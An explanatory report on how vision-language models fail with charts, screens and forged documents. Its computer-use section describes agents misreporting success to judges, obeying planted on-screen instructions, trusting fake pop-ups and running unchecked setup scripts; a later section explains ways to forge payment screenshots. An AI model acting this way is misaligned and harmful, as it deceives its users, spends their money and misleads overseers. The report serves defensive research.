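A simpler approach is to warn the model. Tonglet and colleagues tested this on the same three open models by naming the exact flaw in each misleading chart, information a real user would rarely have. Accuracy rose by at most 4.9 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The warnings did little harm on charts that weren't misleading, where accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +2.4 points.

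Asking a model to judge whether a chart is misleading produces many false alarms. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, gave models definitions of 12 tricks and a collection of real charts, about 31% of them honest. The published precision and recall imply these rates:

| Model | Misleading charts flagged | Honest charts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% |
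| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96% | 75% |

If 100 of every 1,000 charts the manufacturer receives are misleading, then at these rates o3 would flag 90 of them along with about 280 honest ones, so about three out of four flags would be false. That share might be lower for plain business charts, because the honest charts in the test came from an online forum for striking data graphics. Flagged charts would still need a second look at their axes.

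Models do worse when the deception is in the argument. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 social media posts with charts about COVID-19, half of them misleading. The models were told that a chart "may or may not be misleading". The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.23 on a correlation where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is chance. Many of the posts misled through selective data or unsupported claims about causes. A model often can't detect these from the chart alone, and people also disagree about such cases.

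It is less clear whether suspicion makes a model worse at answering questions about honest charts. ChartCynics answered 94% of questions about 122 honest charts correctly, compared with 89% for ChartMoE, a model specialised in charts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChartCynics isn't overly suspicious. But they didn't report how the same model does on these charts without the added suspicion, so the effect of that suspicion on accuracy remains unknown.

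### Blurred and partly covered charts

The supplier's report might also arrive as a bad scan. Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *Losing the Plot*, damaged 100 charts in various ways and asked three models to find the one false statement among five about each chart. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 100:

| Chart | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 70 | 76 | 88 |
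| Strong JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| Strong change in contrast | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Strong defocus blur | 54 | 51 | 50 |
| Strong motion blur | 49 | 45 | 77 |
| Important parts covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |
| Random block covered | 67 | 68 | 87 |

The covered area never exceeded 7% of the image. The researchers chose the important parts to cover using OCR and the attention of a separate vision model, which favoured axis labels, tick marks and legends. The models often answered from what remained visible without mentioning that anything was missing.

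When explaining their wrong answers, the models invented values, misread trends, confused items, added unsupported reasoning steps, and made mistakes converting the chart to a table. Shin and colleagues report that damaging the charts made these errors more frequent, but they don't give a count for each type.

The models also differ in how often they warn about a damaged chart, which accuracy does not measure. With strong motion blur, Claude Sonnet 4 complained about the image or asked for clarification in 25 cases. If none of these counted as correct, it gave 30 wrong answers without a warning, only slightly more than the 24 it gave on undamaged charts. With a strong change in contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro got more answers right (57) but complained only once, which leaves 42 wrong answers without a warning, up from 12. The models complained mostly about blur, so their complaints offer little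 protection against other kinds of damage.

Shin and colleagues suggest using a program that scores image quality to reject poor images automatically. In their own measurements, however, the score did not reliably predict how many questions a model would answer correctly. Strongly pixelated charts had the lowest average quality score, yet Claude answered 72 questions correctly and Gemini 79. Strong JPEG compression and strong changes in contrast had almost the same quality score (0.198 and 0.190), but Gemini answered 85 questions correctly with the compression and 57 with the contrast changes. Checking whether the axis labels and legend are legible may work better, since covering such parts reduced all three models' accuracy more than covering a random block of similar size.

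## Dialogs, pop-ups and screens that change

An office manager gives an AI model control of a computer and writes, "Order the printer on this page if it costs no more than $600, then add the order to our purchasing spreadsheet." The model is acting as a computer-use agent, which operates software by looking at the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. If it misreads the screen, it can spend the office's money before anyone notices.

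### The agent's loop

The agent works in a loop. Software captures the screen and sends the image to the model, along with the manager's request and a record of the steps so far. The model writes the next action, such as a click 612 pixels from the left edge and 340 from the top. The software performs the action and captures the screen again. The loop ends when the model marks the task as complete.

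Some agents name a control, such as the button labelled "Place order", instead of giving its position, and the browser finds it. This requires software that exposes a machine-readable list of its controls. Web pages usually provide one, but desktop programs don't do so consistently, so many agents rely on screenshots and coordinates.

The loop can fail if the model aims at the wrong spot, mistakes a picture of a dialog for a real one, or obeys an instruction that a stranger put on the page. It can also fail if the screen changes before the click arrives.

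### Missing the right control

Shrinking a screenshot makes it harder for a model to click accurately, as well as to read text. When a 4K screenshot is shrunk to fit the standard Claude tier, each pixel in the smaller image covers 2.64 screen pixels in both height and width. A button 24 pixels tall on the screen is 9 pixels tall in that image. If the model aims for the button's centre but is 5 pixels too high or too low in the smaller image, the click lands 13 pixels off on the screen and just misses the button.

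Newer models are far better at finding controls on a screen. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) cites an early accuracy of 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark that tests this in professional software. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 92.7% on the same benchmark.

Small error rates still add up over many clicks. If each click had a 92.7% chance of hitting its target, an agent would get 20 in a row right only 22% of the time. Most buttons are easier to hit than those in crowded professional software, though. An agent can also often see from the next screenshot that it missed and try again, but trying again doesn't undo a stray click that has already placed an order.

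### Fake dialogs

A browser's real security warning and an advert that imitates one both reach the model as pixels, so the model has to work out from the image whether the browser or an advertiser produced the warning.

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested agents on 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks with deceptive pop-ups added. The agents were based on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a pop-up was on the screen, they clicked it 86% of the time on average.

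The published success rates average 34.7% without pop-ups and 18.5% with them, a relative drop of 47%. Clicking a pop-up did nothing in these tests, so the drop reflects only distraction and wasted steps. A real pop-up could lead to a malicious website.

Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups, or labelling the pop-ups as advertisements, reduced the click rate by no more than a quarter. But the pop-ups had an unrealistic advantage, because their text echoed the user's request. When the researchers instead guessed the request from what was on the screen and based the text on that, the click rate fell by 61% on average.

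Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, looked for the cause inside small open models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, they compared each layer's attention to a pop-up's close and confirm buttons. Up to about layer 21, the pattern was nearly the same whether or not the model went on to close the pop-up, but in later layers the two cases diverged.

Multiplying the weights of these late layers by 1.1 made the model worse at closing pop-ups, while doing the same to layers 7 to 18 made it much better. With layers 7 to 18 strengthened, it closed 66% of one set of small pop-ups unrelated to the task, up from 21%. But the test counted only closing the pop-up as correct, so these scores don't show whether the model can tell a fake dialog from a genuine "Save changes?" box.

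A study from April 2026 tested newer models with pop-ups that fit the situation better. In Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, a language model wrote each pop-up to match what the agent was doing at that moment. Each agent tried 50 such tasks three times, and a task counted as a failure if the agent accepted the pop-up in at least one of the three runs:

| Model | Pop-up tasks failed |
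|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 94% |
| Six open models | 92–100% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 86% from 2024, which is a share of single steps. The gap between the two Claude models is more informative. Opus considered where a box had come from and dismissed one with the words "this is NOT a legitimate Chrome dialog". Sonnet read such boxes correctly but tended to treat them as genuine, so sharper vision wouldn't have helped it, though better judgement about who controls which part of the screen might have.

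Warnings help some models more than others. Ding and colleagues added a safety prompt to 50 varied tasks that Opus had failed in all three runs. The failure rate fell from 100% to 50% for Opus and from 98% to 84% for Sonnet, while the open model EvoCUA-8B still failed every task. Opus would probably have passed some of these tasks on a rerun even without the prompt, because the researchers had selected tasks it always failed. MirrorGuard, a system that monitors and corrects an agent's reasoning, cut EvoCUA-8B's failure rate to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

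### On-screen text that gives instructions

A page can also mislead an agent with a plain sentence. Suppose a customer review on the printer's page says that purchasing assistants must add the five-year warranty. The manager never asked for a warranty, but the model may treat the sentence as part of its instructions. Researchers call this prompt injection. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* that text in a screenshot can bypass filters that check only text input.

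To solve this problem, the agent needs a rule about whose words count as instructions. Better reading isn't a solution and may make the problem worse, since a model has to read the review to obey it. Ding and colleagues found that even careful models lacked this rule. In 13 of their tasks, a software project contained a harmful setup script. Both Claude models trusted the project's README, a file that explains how to use it, and ran such scripts without opening them to see what they did.

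Training can make models more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rates. Developers can also restrict the actions that on-screen text can trigger, even if it misleads the model.

### The gap between looking and clicking

Even an agent that reads a screenshot perfectly is acting on an old image of the screen. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds, most of it probably spent waiting for the model to respond.

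Suppose the shop updates the printer's price every *T* = 30 seconds. If the gap lasts Δ seconds, the chance that an update falls within it is

$$P = \frac{\Delta}{T} = \frac{6.5}{30} \approx 22\%$$

The figure would be 44% with the longest gap Xu measured. A person who sees the price change while reaching for the mouse can stop, but the agent can't react because it receives no picture between the screenshot and the click.

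Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites whose contents changed in ordinary ways. Every agent failed on at least one of three kinds of change:

- **Layout.** On the Forbes homepage, an advert can load late and cover part of the link that the agent is about to click.
- **Data.** A ticket costs $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks, although the user set a limit of $600.
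- **Expiry.** A one-time login code runs out while the agent is still deciding what to do. If it requests a new code and takes just as long again, it may never log in.

Agents that named a control instead of a position often coped with layout changes. If the button moves, the agent still clicks it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails instead of hitting something else. Naming the control doesn't help when the data changes, because the agent clicks the intended button and still breaks the user's instruction.

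Xu's remedy is to check the screen again just before the click. A program takes a new screenshot and compares it with the old one, first in a 160 × 160 pixel square around the target and then across the rest of the screen. It also looks for suspicious new windows. If it finds a significant change, it cancels the click.

This recheck stopped the click in all 180 trials in which a window or overlay visibly changed the screen. It needs no AI model and took less than 0.1 seconds. Asking a model to compare the screenshots would add about five seconds, and by then the new screenshot would also be out of date.

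For the printer, a gap of 0.1 seconds would reduce the chance of an unnoticed price update from 22% to 0.3%, but only if the recheck detects the new price. Outside the square around the target, the recheck reacts only if more than 0.2% of the pixels change, which is about 4,100 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen. Turning a "5" into a "7" changes a few hundred pixels at most, so the recheck would probably miss a new price more than 80 pixels away from the button.

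The program raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Web pages with moving adverts would probably cause more false alarms than the quiet desktop on which Xu calibrated the program.

Jiang and colleagues instead record changes to a web page's text and layout while the model is processing. This can catch a single changed digit, but it works only in a browser, and an unrelated update to the page may also stop the agent. A program could read the printer's price from the page's code just before the agent acts and compare it with $600.

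### Buttons that do something else

A program defines a button's label separately from what the button does when clicked. A page can put an invisible control in the same place as a visible button, so that the invisible one receives the click. An agent can then read "Place order" correctly, click in the right place and trigger something else.

Xu tested a hidden control on a checkout page, with 45 trials per model. The control sent the order form to the wrong destination in every trial with Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-plus, and in 91% of trials with GPT-4o. Rechecking the screen did not reveal the change, because the page looked the same before and after. With Claude, the recheck cancelled only one of 45 clicks, and that was because of an unrelated animation.

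Better vision can't help a model detect the hidden control, because the screenshot contains no trace of it. A person looking at the page would be fooled too. Jones and colleagues list weaknesses of current agents, including their failure to check that a button does what its label says.

The attacker in Xu's experiment could run software on the same computer, for example through a malicious browser extension. Such software could do plenty of harm without an agent. But the owner of a dishonest website doesn't need this access, because they already decide what the site's buttons do. To detect the problem, a program would have to inspect the page's code or check afterwards where the order went.

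### Judging from screenshots whether a task is done

When an agent reports that it has finished a task, such as ordering a printer and updating a spreadsheet, developers often use a second model to judge from screenshots whether the report is true. They also use these judgments to train agents, so a judge that approves failed work can teach an agent to repeat the failure.

A screenshot can look right even when the task has failed. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving the file. Such cases may be common. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, sorted 321 desktop tasks by the evidence needed to judge them. The screen was typically enough for only 40. Another 192 required checking an output file, and 89 depended on settings or other information that the screen didn't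 show.

In an early test, *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) showed five models the final screenshot of tasks on a Mac and asked whether each task had been completed. The best result was 73% correct. This figure combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. If a model rejects a successful printer order, someone spends a minute checking it, but if it approves a failed one, the office is left without a printer and nobody knows the order failed.

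Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, counted the two errors separately. They had people label 1,019 recorded runs, 57% of them failures, and asked 27 models to judge each run from its last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions. The hard cases in the last column come from a subset of 284 runs, mostly ones that the human labellers had disagreed on:

| Judge | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs approved | Failed runs approved, hard cases |
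|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.9% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.2% | 12.2% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 13.8% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.5% | 19.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.9% | 45.1% | 97.5% |

Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders and 200 of them fail. At Claude Opus 4.8's rates, the judge would approve 729 of the successful orders and 22 of the failed ones, so about 3% of the approved orders would be failures. If the orders were like the hard cases, that share would be about 10%.

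The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while selecting different screenshots changed only 5 to 7%. Rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6 to 9%, so the choice of screenshots had no effect beyond this noise. An agent that wrongly but confidently reports success can therefore mislead the judge as well as the user. A majority vote of three top models was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge, because the models tended to misjudge the same runs.

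Other results look better for model judges. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), Qwen3-VL-Plus agreed closely with two human annotators on 100 tasks, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Its false approvals occurred when another window covered the relevant part of the screen. But the annotators also worked from recordings of the runs, so they could have missed an unsaved file too.

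Letting the judge look beyond the screen reduces false approvals. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that can open files and query databases after the agent has finished. It treats the agent's report as a claim that still needs evidence. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, these are the shares of failed runs that it approved:

| Tasks | Judging from supplied observations | Also checking files and databases |
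|---|---|---|
| Android phone (AndroidWorld) | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| Desktop (OSWorld) | 27.9% | 13.9% |
| Scientific software (ScienceBoard) | 24.8% | 5.4% |

Part of the improvement comes from the new judge giving no verdict on 22% of the desktop runs, which the researchers counted as not approved. This makes sense for the printer order, because someone can look up an unclear case.

Shi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 judged 78.5% of runs correctly from the first and last screenshots, and 86.9% when it could inspect files and settings. With this access, it approved 8 of 169 failed runs but rejected 34 of 152 successful ones.

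The two best screenshot-based methods in their comparison approved only 5 to 6% of failed runs but rejected about 35% of successful ones. Unlike the lenient judges in *OSReward*, these judges were too strict, perhaps because they had no account from the agent to persuade them. In one case, an agent had correctly updated a spreadsheet file, but the window still showed the old values, so the screenshot-based judge rejected the run.

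### What newer agents have improved

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra compares it with its predecessor and with several Claude models. OSWorld 2.0 tests an agent on desktop tasks and gives partial credit. Agents' Last Exam is another test that OpenAI lists under computer use. The last row shows the share of unsafe outcomes in OpenAI's own safety test, so lower is better:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
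|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | 76.9% | – | 87.3% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | – | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 48.7% | – |
| OpenAI's safety test | 2.4% | 22.0% | 11.5% | 18.3% | 9.5% |

The OSWorld team produced Claude Opus 5's score on that benchmark. Claude Fable 5's ScreenSpot-Pro score comes from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. All these figures date from September 2026, and both companies have since released newer models.

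Of these tests, ScreenSpot-Pro comes closest to isolating the ability to find a control on the screen, and better vision has largely solved that problem. Resisting fake dialogs and planted instructions takes judgement about whom to trust, which is better in stronger models but still imperfect. Even a model that read every pixel correctly would make the remaining mistakes, because they arise from facts that the screenshot doesn't contain: a price that changes after the capture, a button with a hidden function, or a file that the agent never saved.

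Faster models narrow the gap between looking at the screen and clicking. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, 47% less than Sol. If the saving applied equally to every step, a gap of 6.5 seconds would shrink to about 3.4 seconds, and the chance of a price update during the gap would fall from 22% to 11%. A quick recheck before each click reduces the risk of missing an update much more, provided that it includes the price.

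The fall in unsafe outcomes from 22.0% to 2.4% is large, but it was measured on tasks OpenAI selected because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. If OpenAI found these tasks by looking for Sol's failures, they would make Sol look worse than the other models. All the models probably have much lower rates in everyday use. OpenAI also ran the rival models in its own simplified setup, without all the safeguards their makers may provide.

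In the same test, OpenAI added Auto-review, a system outside the model that can block an agent's actions. Sol's rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 22.0% to 4.3%, and Astra's fell from 2.4% to 1.8%. Adding Auto-review to Sol reduced unsafe outcomes by about four fifths, nearly as much as replacing Sol with Astra did.

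## Forged screenshots and documents

Suppose the laptop buyer never paid the $1,480, and the screenshot they sent to the shop is forged. Reading the screenshot correctly won't stop the shop from losing the laptop. *Image Generation and Learning Strategy for Deep Document Forgery Detection* (2023) points out that OCR software makes no error when it transcribes edited text, even if a person would notice the edit at once, because it is designed to convert whatever text the picture contains.

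### Three ways to forge a screenshot

Suppose the buyer did once pay the shop $14.80 for a cable and can still open the bank's confirmation page for that payment.

The buyer could take a screenshot of that page and change only the amount. Conventional editing software leaves traces. Digits copied from elsewhere in the image appear twice, pixel for pixel, and pasted digits often have a sharp border or a different compression pattern from their surroundings. AI editing tools mostly avoid these traces because they draw new pixels that blend in with the font and background. A slight difference in noise, the random variation between neighbouring pixels, may remain. The new amount may also contradict something else on the page, such as the account balance.

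The buyer could instead have an image generator draw the whole page from a description, so there is no border between genuine and altered parts. But generators typically enlarge a smaller internal version of the picture, which can leave regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. The page may also contain mistakes, such as sums that don't add up or a reference number in a format the bank doesn't use.

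The third method needs no image editing. A browser's developer tools let anyone change the text of a page on their own computer, including a bank's confirmation page. The buyer changes the amount on the screen to $1,480.00, which leaves the bank's records unchanged, and takes an ordinary screenshot. The browser draws the new amount with the same font, colour and smoothing as for a real payment. If the buyer also gets the date and other details right, the screenshot can be identical to one of a genuine $1,480 payment, and no program can then tell the two apart from the pixels. The imitation banking apps that British police warn of cause the same problem.

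The main benchmarks for forged text images, such as AIForge-Doc and SynCred-Bench, test only the first two methods.

### Redrawing a single number

For *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered one number in each of 4,061 real receipts and forms. They cropped the number with some of its surroundings, had one of two AI tools (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image or Ideogram v2 Edit) redraw the crop with a new value, and pasted only the number's own rectangle back into the original. Such an edit takes less than a second and costs about a cent. In the median forgery, the altered rectangle covers 0.92% of the image.

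The researchers then gave 812 forged and 812 genuine images to three detectors. TruFor, a general forgery detector, looks for breaks in the noise pattern that a camera leaves across a photo. DocTamper's detector, which its developers trained on conventionally edited documents, looks for irregularities in compression and lettering. The third was GPT-4o, which they asked whether any number had been digitally altered.

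The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random forged image as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5. The first column holds the developers' own results on older kinds of forgery. The last comes from an April 2026 successor to the study, which used OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2 to make more than 3,000 forgeries. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reported its scores, which appear to be on the same scale:

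| Detector | Older forgeries | AIForge-Doc | GPT Image 2 forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.563 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.509 | – |

GPT-4o and DocTamper did little or no better than guessing, while TruFor retained some ability to detect forgeries on AIForge-Doc but lost most of it against the newer generator. TruFor's earlier score of 0.96 was for natural photographs, so part of its drop may come from the switch to documents. In the successor study, people identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, no better than the machines. GPT Image 2 classified its own forgeries as genuine in nearly 85% of cases.

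TruFor's map of suspicious pixels was better than its verdicts on whole images. Within the AIForge-Doc images, the map ranked altered pixels above unaltered ones fairly reliably, with a pixel-level AUC of 0.916. TruFor failed mainly at turning this weak local signal into a decision about the whole image, and Wu and colleagues suggest that recalibrating it might recover much of the lost performance. TruFor's performance also varied with the editing tool, from 0.778 on Gemini's edits to 0.521 on Ideogram's, although the test included only 85 Ideogram edits.

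One of the researchers works for Scam AI, which sells forgery detection. The company benefits if existing tools look weak, but it has published both datasets, so others can repeat the tests.

### Receipts with wrong sums

*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which also has ties to Scam AI, appears to find the opposite. The researchers collected 300 genuine receipts and generated 935 fake ones. GPT-4o wrote the text of each fake receipt, including prices, tax and totals, and OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-1 then drew a photo of it.

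Claude Sonnet 4 detected 97.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the genuine receipts (its false positive rate). Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most forgeries and most of its flags are correct, was 0.975. That score is inflated because 76% of the images were fake, so calling every receipt fake would have scored 0.862. The imbalance doesn't explain the low false positive rate, since calling every receipt fake would have wrongly flagged all the genuine ones.

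Arithmetic errors exposed many of the fakes. The image generator draws numbers as shapes and doesn't calculate them, so a receipt may list items that add up to $24.74 above a subtotal of $24.99. Claude reported an arithmetic error on 97.2% of the fake receipts and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 85.9%, but Llama 4 Scout did so on only 10.4% and missed almost nine out of ten fakes. The researchers had no independently checked list of errors to compare these reports with.

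The human annotators spent a median of 14 seconds on each receipt and rated only how realistic it looked; nobody asked them to add up the prices. They saw a larger visual difference between real and fake receipts than any of the models did. But when the researchers converted the ratings into verdicts, the annotators caught only 77% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine receipts.

Arithmetic errors will become a less useful clue, since a forger can calculate the sums before generating the image and use a newer generator that copies the given text more accurately. Claude would probably still detect many of these receipts. When Zhang and colleagues ignored detections that depended on arithmetic alone, Claude's estimated F1 score fell only to 0.918, because it also noticed visual flaws and implausible addresses, though a forger can correct the addresses too.

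The clue doesn't help in the laptop case, because a bank transfer has only one amount and there is nothing to add up. It also doesn't help with many of the altered fields in AIForge-Doc, about a third of which are phone numbers or parts of street addresses. This partly explains why GPT-4o did so badly on AIForge-Doc while Claude did so well on whole receipts. The choice of model also matters. GPT-5 Nano caught just 53% of the fake receipts, and Wu and colleagues didn't test any Claude model on single altered numbers.

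### Generated notices, pages and payment records

The receipts in that study came from a generator that OpenAI has since replaced. In June 2026, *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on 600 images from GPT Image 2. The images fall into six groups of 100: news pages, official notices, platform interfaces such as chat windows, credentials and payment records, charts and dashboards, and exam materials. Some look like clean screenshots, while others imitate scans, faxes, cropped or compressed copies, or photos of paper or a screen.

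The researchers also collected 450 real images of the same kinds. They asked 15 vision-language models whether each image was AI-generated and how confident they were. For the last column of the table, they raised the confidence required to flag an image as AI-generated until each model flagged at most 5% of the real images. Models already below 5% kept their original scores.

| Judge | Generated images flagged | Real images flagged | Generated images flagged, false alarms at most 5% |
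|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 2.2% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5V Turbo | 59.7% | 39.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0.0% |
| Average of 15 models | 31.2% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |
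| People, majority of five | 63.0% | 27.0% | – |

The two Claude models account for most of the 10.5% average; the other 13 models average only 2.5%. Llama detected the most forgeries of any model, but only because it called almost everything fake. GPT-4o dropped to zero because it was at least as confident about its false alarms as about its correct detections, so no confidence threshold could separate them.

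The last column is somewhat unfair to cautious models. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged very few real images, so it had room to catch more forgeries by accepting more false alarms, but the measure doesn't lower a model's threshold for flagging an image.

Detection rates varied widely by type of image. The models caught 49.5% of the credentials and payment records on average, but only 23.3% of the platform interfaces. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 90% and 46%. The benchmark counts a payment confirmation inside an app as a payment record, so Opus might do better than 69.5% on a generated version of the laptop buyer's screenshot. But detection would probably be much worse if the buyer made it look like a photo of a screen. On images in that style, the models averaged 18.1% and Opus 39.1%. Hive AI caught 95.3%, though the set contains only 64 such images.

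In the study, 20 university students judged 100 generated and 100 real images, with five students judging each image. Individually, the students caught 60.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real images. Using the majority judgment for each image mainly reduced the false alarms.

GPT Image 2 made all 600 images, because the researchers found no other generator that could produce convincing ones at the time. A detector may therefore have done well by recognising features specific to its images. The benchmark also counts an image as a forgery only if AI made it, regardless of whether its content is true.

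### Layout as a false sign of authenticity

Yang and colleagues examined the explanations models gave when they called generated images real. Of these explanations, 66.1% mentioned a structured layout or template, 61.1% the conventions of an interface or screenshot, 46.9% lettering, and 46.0% camera angle or lighting. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Flash accepted a fake GitHub page as real with 95% confidence because its text, layout and controls matched normal web rendering.

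This is poor reasoning, because a feature supports authenticity only if forgeries tend to lack it. Its strength as evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{correct layout} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{correct layout} \mid \text{forged})}$$

Suppose 98% of genuine bank pages have a correct layout. If older generators got the layout right in 20% of forgeries, a correct layout multiplies the odds that the page is genuine by 4.9. If newer generators get it right in 95% of forgeries, a correct layout multiplies the odds by only 1.03, so it is almost worthless as evidence. Models that treat neat text as proof that a page is genuine may be applying a rule that worked for older generators. Several explanations included the claim that AI usually struggles with legible text.

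However, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe what caused its answer. The model might reach its verdict for other reasons and mention the layout afterwards. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change only the layout and see whether the verdict changes.

The comparison of styles comes a little closer to such a test. Across nine commercial models, the detection rate was 11.1 percentage points lower for images that imitated photos of screens than for clean digital images, 10.3 points lower for cropped images, and 9.4 points higher for fake faxes. Simple compression had almost no effect, so lower image quality alone doesn't explain the pattern. Glare and a visible screen edge may lead the models to attribute odd details to the photography rather than to forgery. But the mix of documents also differs between styles, which could account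 for some of the difference.

### Screenshots, compression and specialised detectors

Two larger benchmarks include many genuine screenshots. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 real images for *TextFake*, of which 8,002 are screenshots and the rest photos or scans of paper. They used four generators to make 10,000 fakes with a similar mix of topics and formats, in 28 languages. They then removed the metadata and saved every image in the same format, so a detector couldn't separate real from fake by file type.

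No method classified more than 80% of the images correctly. These are the rates for the three vision-language models and three of the 14 specialised detectors:

| Detector | Generated images flagged | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GAPL | 76.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 2.6% |
| DFFreq | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| NPR | 24.7% | 0.5% |

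Gemini's two rates don't match its published overall accuracy of 77.9%, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong. All three vision-language models were 12 to 13 points less accurate on screenshots than on images of paper, which give them more to examine, such as texture, folds and surroundings. Most specialised detectors were less accurate on images of paper, perhaps because they mistake paper grain and camera noise for traces left by a generator.

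Detection is also harder when an image contains dense text, such as a page of bank transactions. Many specialised detectors look for unusual high-frequency detail, meaning abrupt changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, but genuine small print is full of such changes too. CNNDetection, an older detector, was 89.1% accurate on the tenth of images with the least text and 48.1% accurate on the tenth with the most. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 72.5%.

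The detector NPR looks for the patterns among neighbouring pixels that enlargement leaves behind. It caught only a quarter of the fakes in TextFake, but 81.2% of those in *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where it wrongly flagged about 3% of the real images. *TextRich* tested it on 12,095 images, which included 1,000 real and 1,000 generated interface screenshots. About half of the 12,095 came from GPT Image 2.

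File formats may explain part of this difference. In TextRich, the generated images are PNG files, which preserve every pixel, while some real images, including interface screenshots, are JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space. NPR may therefore have been partly detecting the file format. When Wang and colleagues saved the images as JPEGs of moderate quality, NPR's detection rate dropped to nearly zero in all six categories.

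Compression can also bias a detector toward one answer. In TextFake, DFFreq labelled every image real under stronger JPEG compression and almost every image fake when noise was added. Compression reduced the accuracy of GAPL, the best method on unchanged images, from 79.3% to 57.1%. Messaging apps often compress pictures, so a shop that receives screenshots over chat can't assume a detector will work as well on them as it did on the original files.

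Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open vision-language model. It caught 61.4% of the generated interface screenshots and wrongly flagged at most 5 of the 1,000 real ones. But the real screenshots came from a 2020 collection of mobile app designs, so the model may have recognised some fakes by their newer look. It caught only 6.9% of the fake table images.

Better training data may help specialised detectors. Qu (2026), in *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image*, argues that earlier datasets cover too few languages, generators and kinds of image to produce a robust detector. Some errors also come from how detectors process images. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) describes a detector that works through a document in square tiles. When the edge of a tile cut a word in two, the detector often flagged the fragment as forged.

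### Identity cards and PDF files

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026) concluded that public image generators, including the Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano-Banana families, can imitate the general look of identity documents, but their output fails forensic checks. Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study, which has the same title, lists unstable lettering, overly smooth textures and missing security features as flaws.

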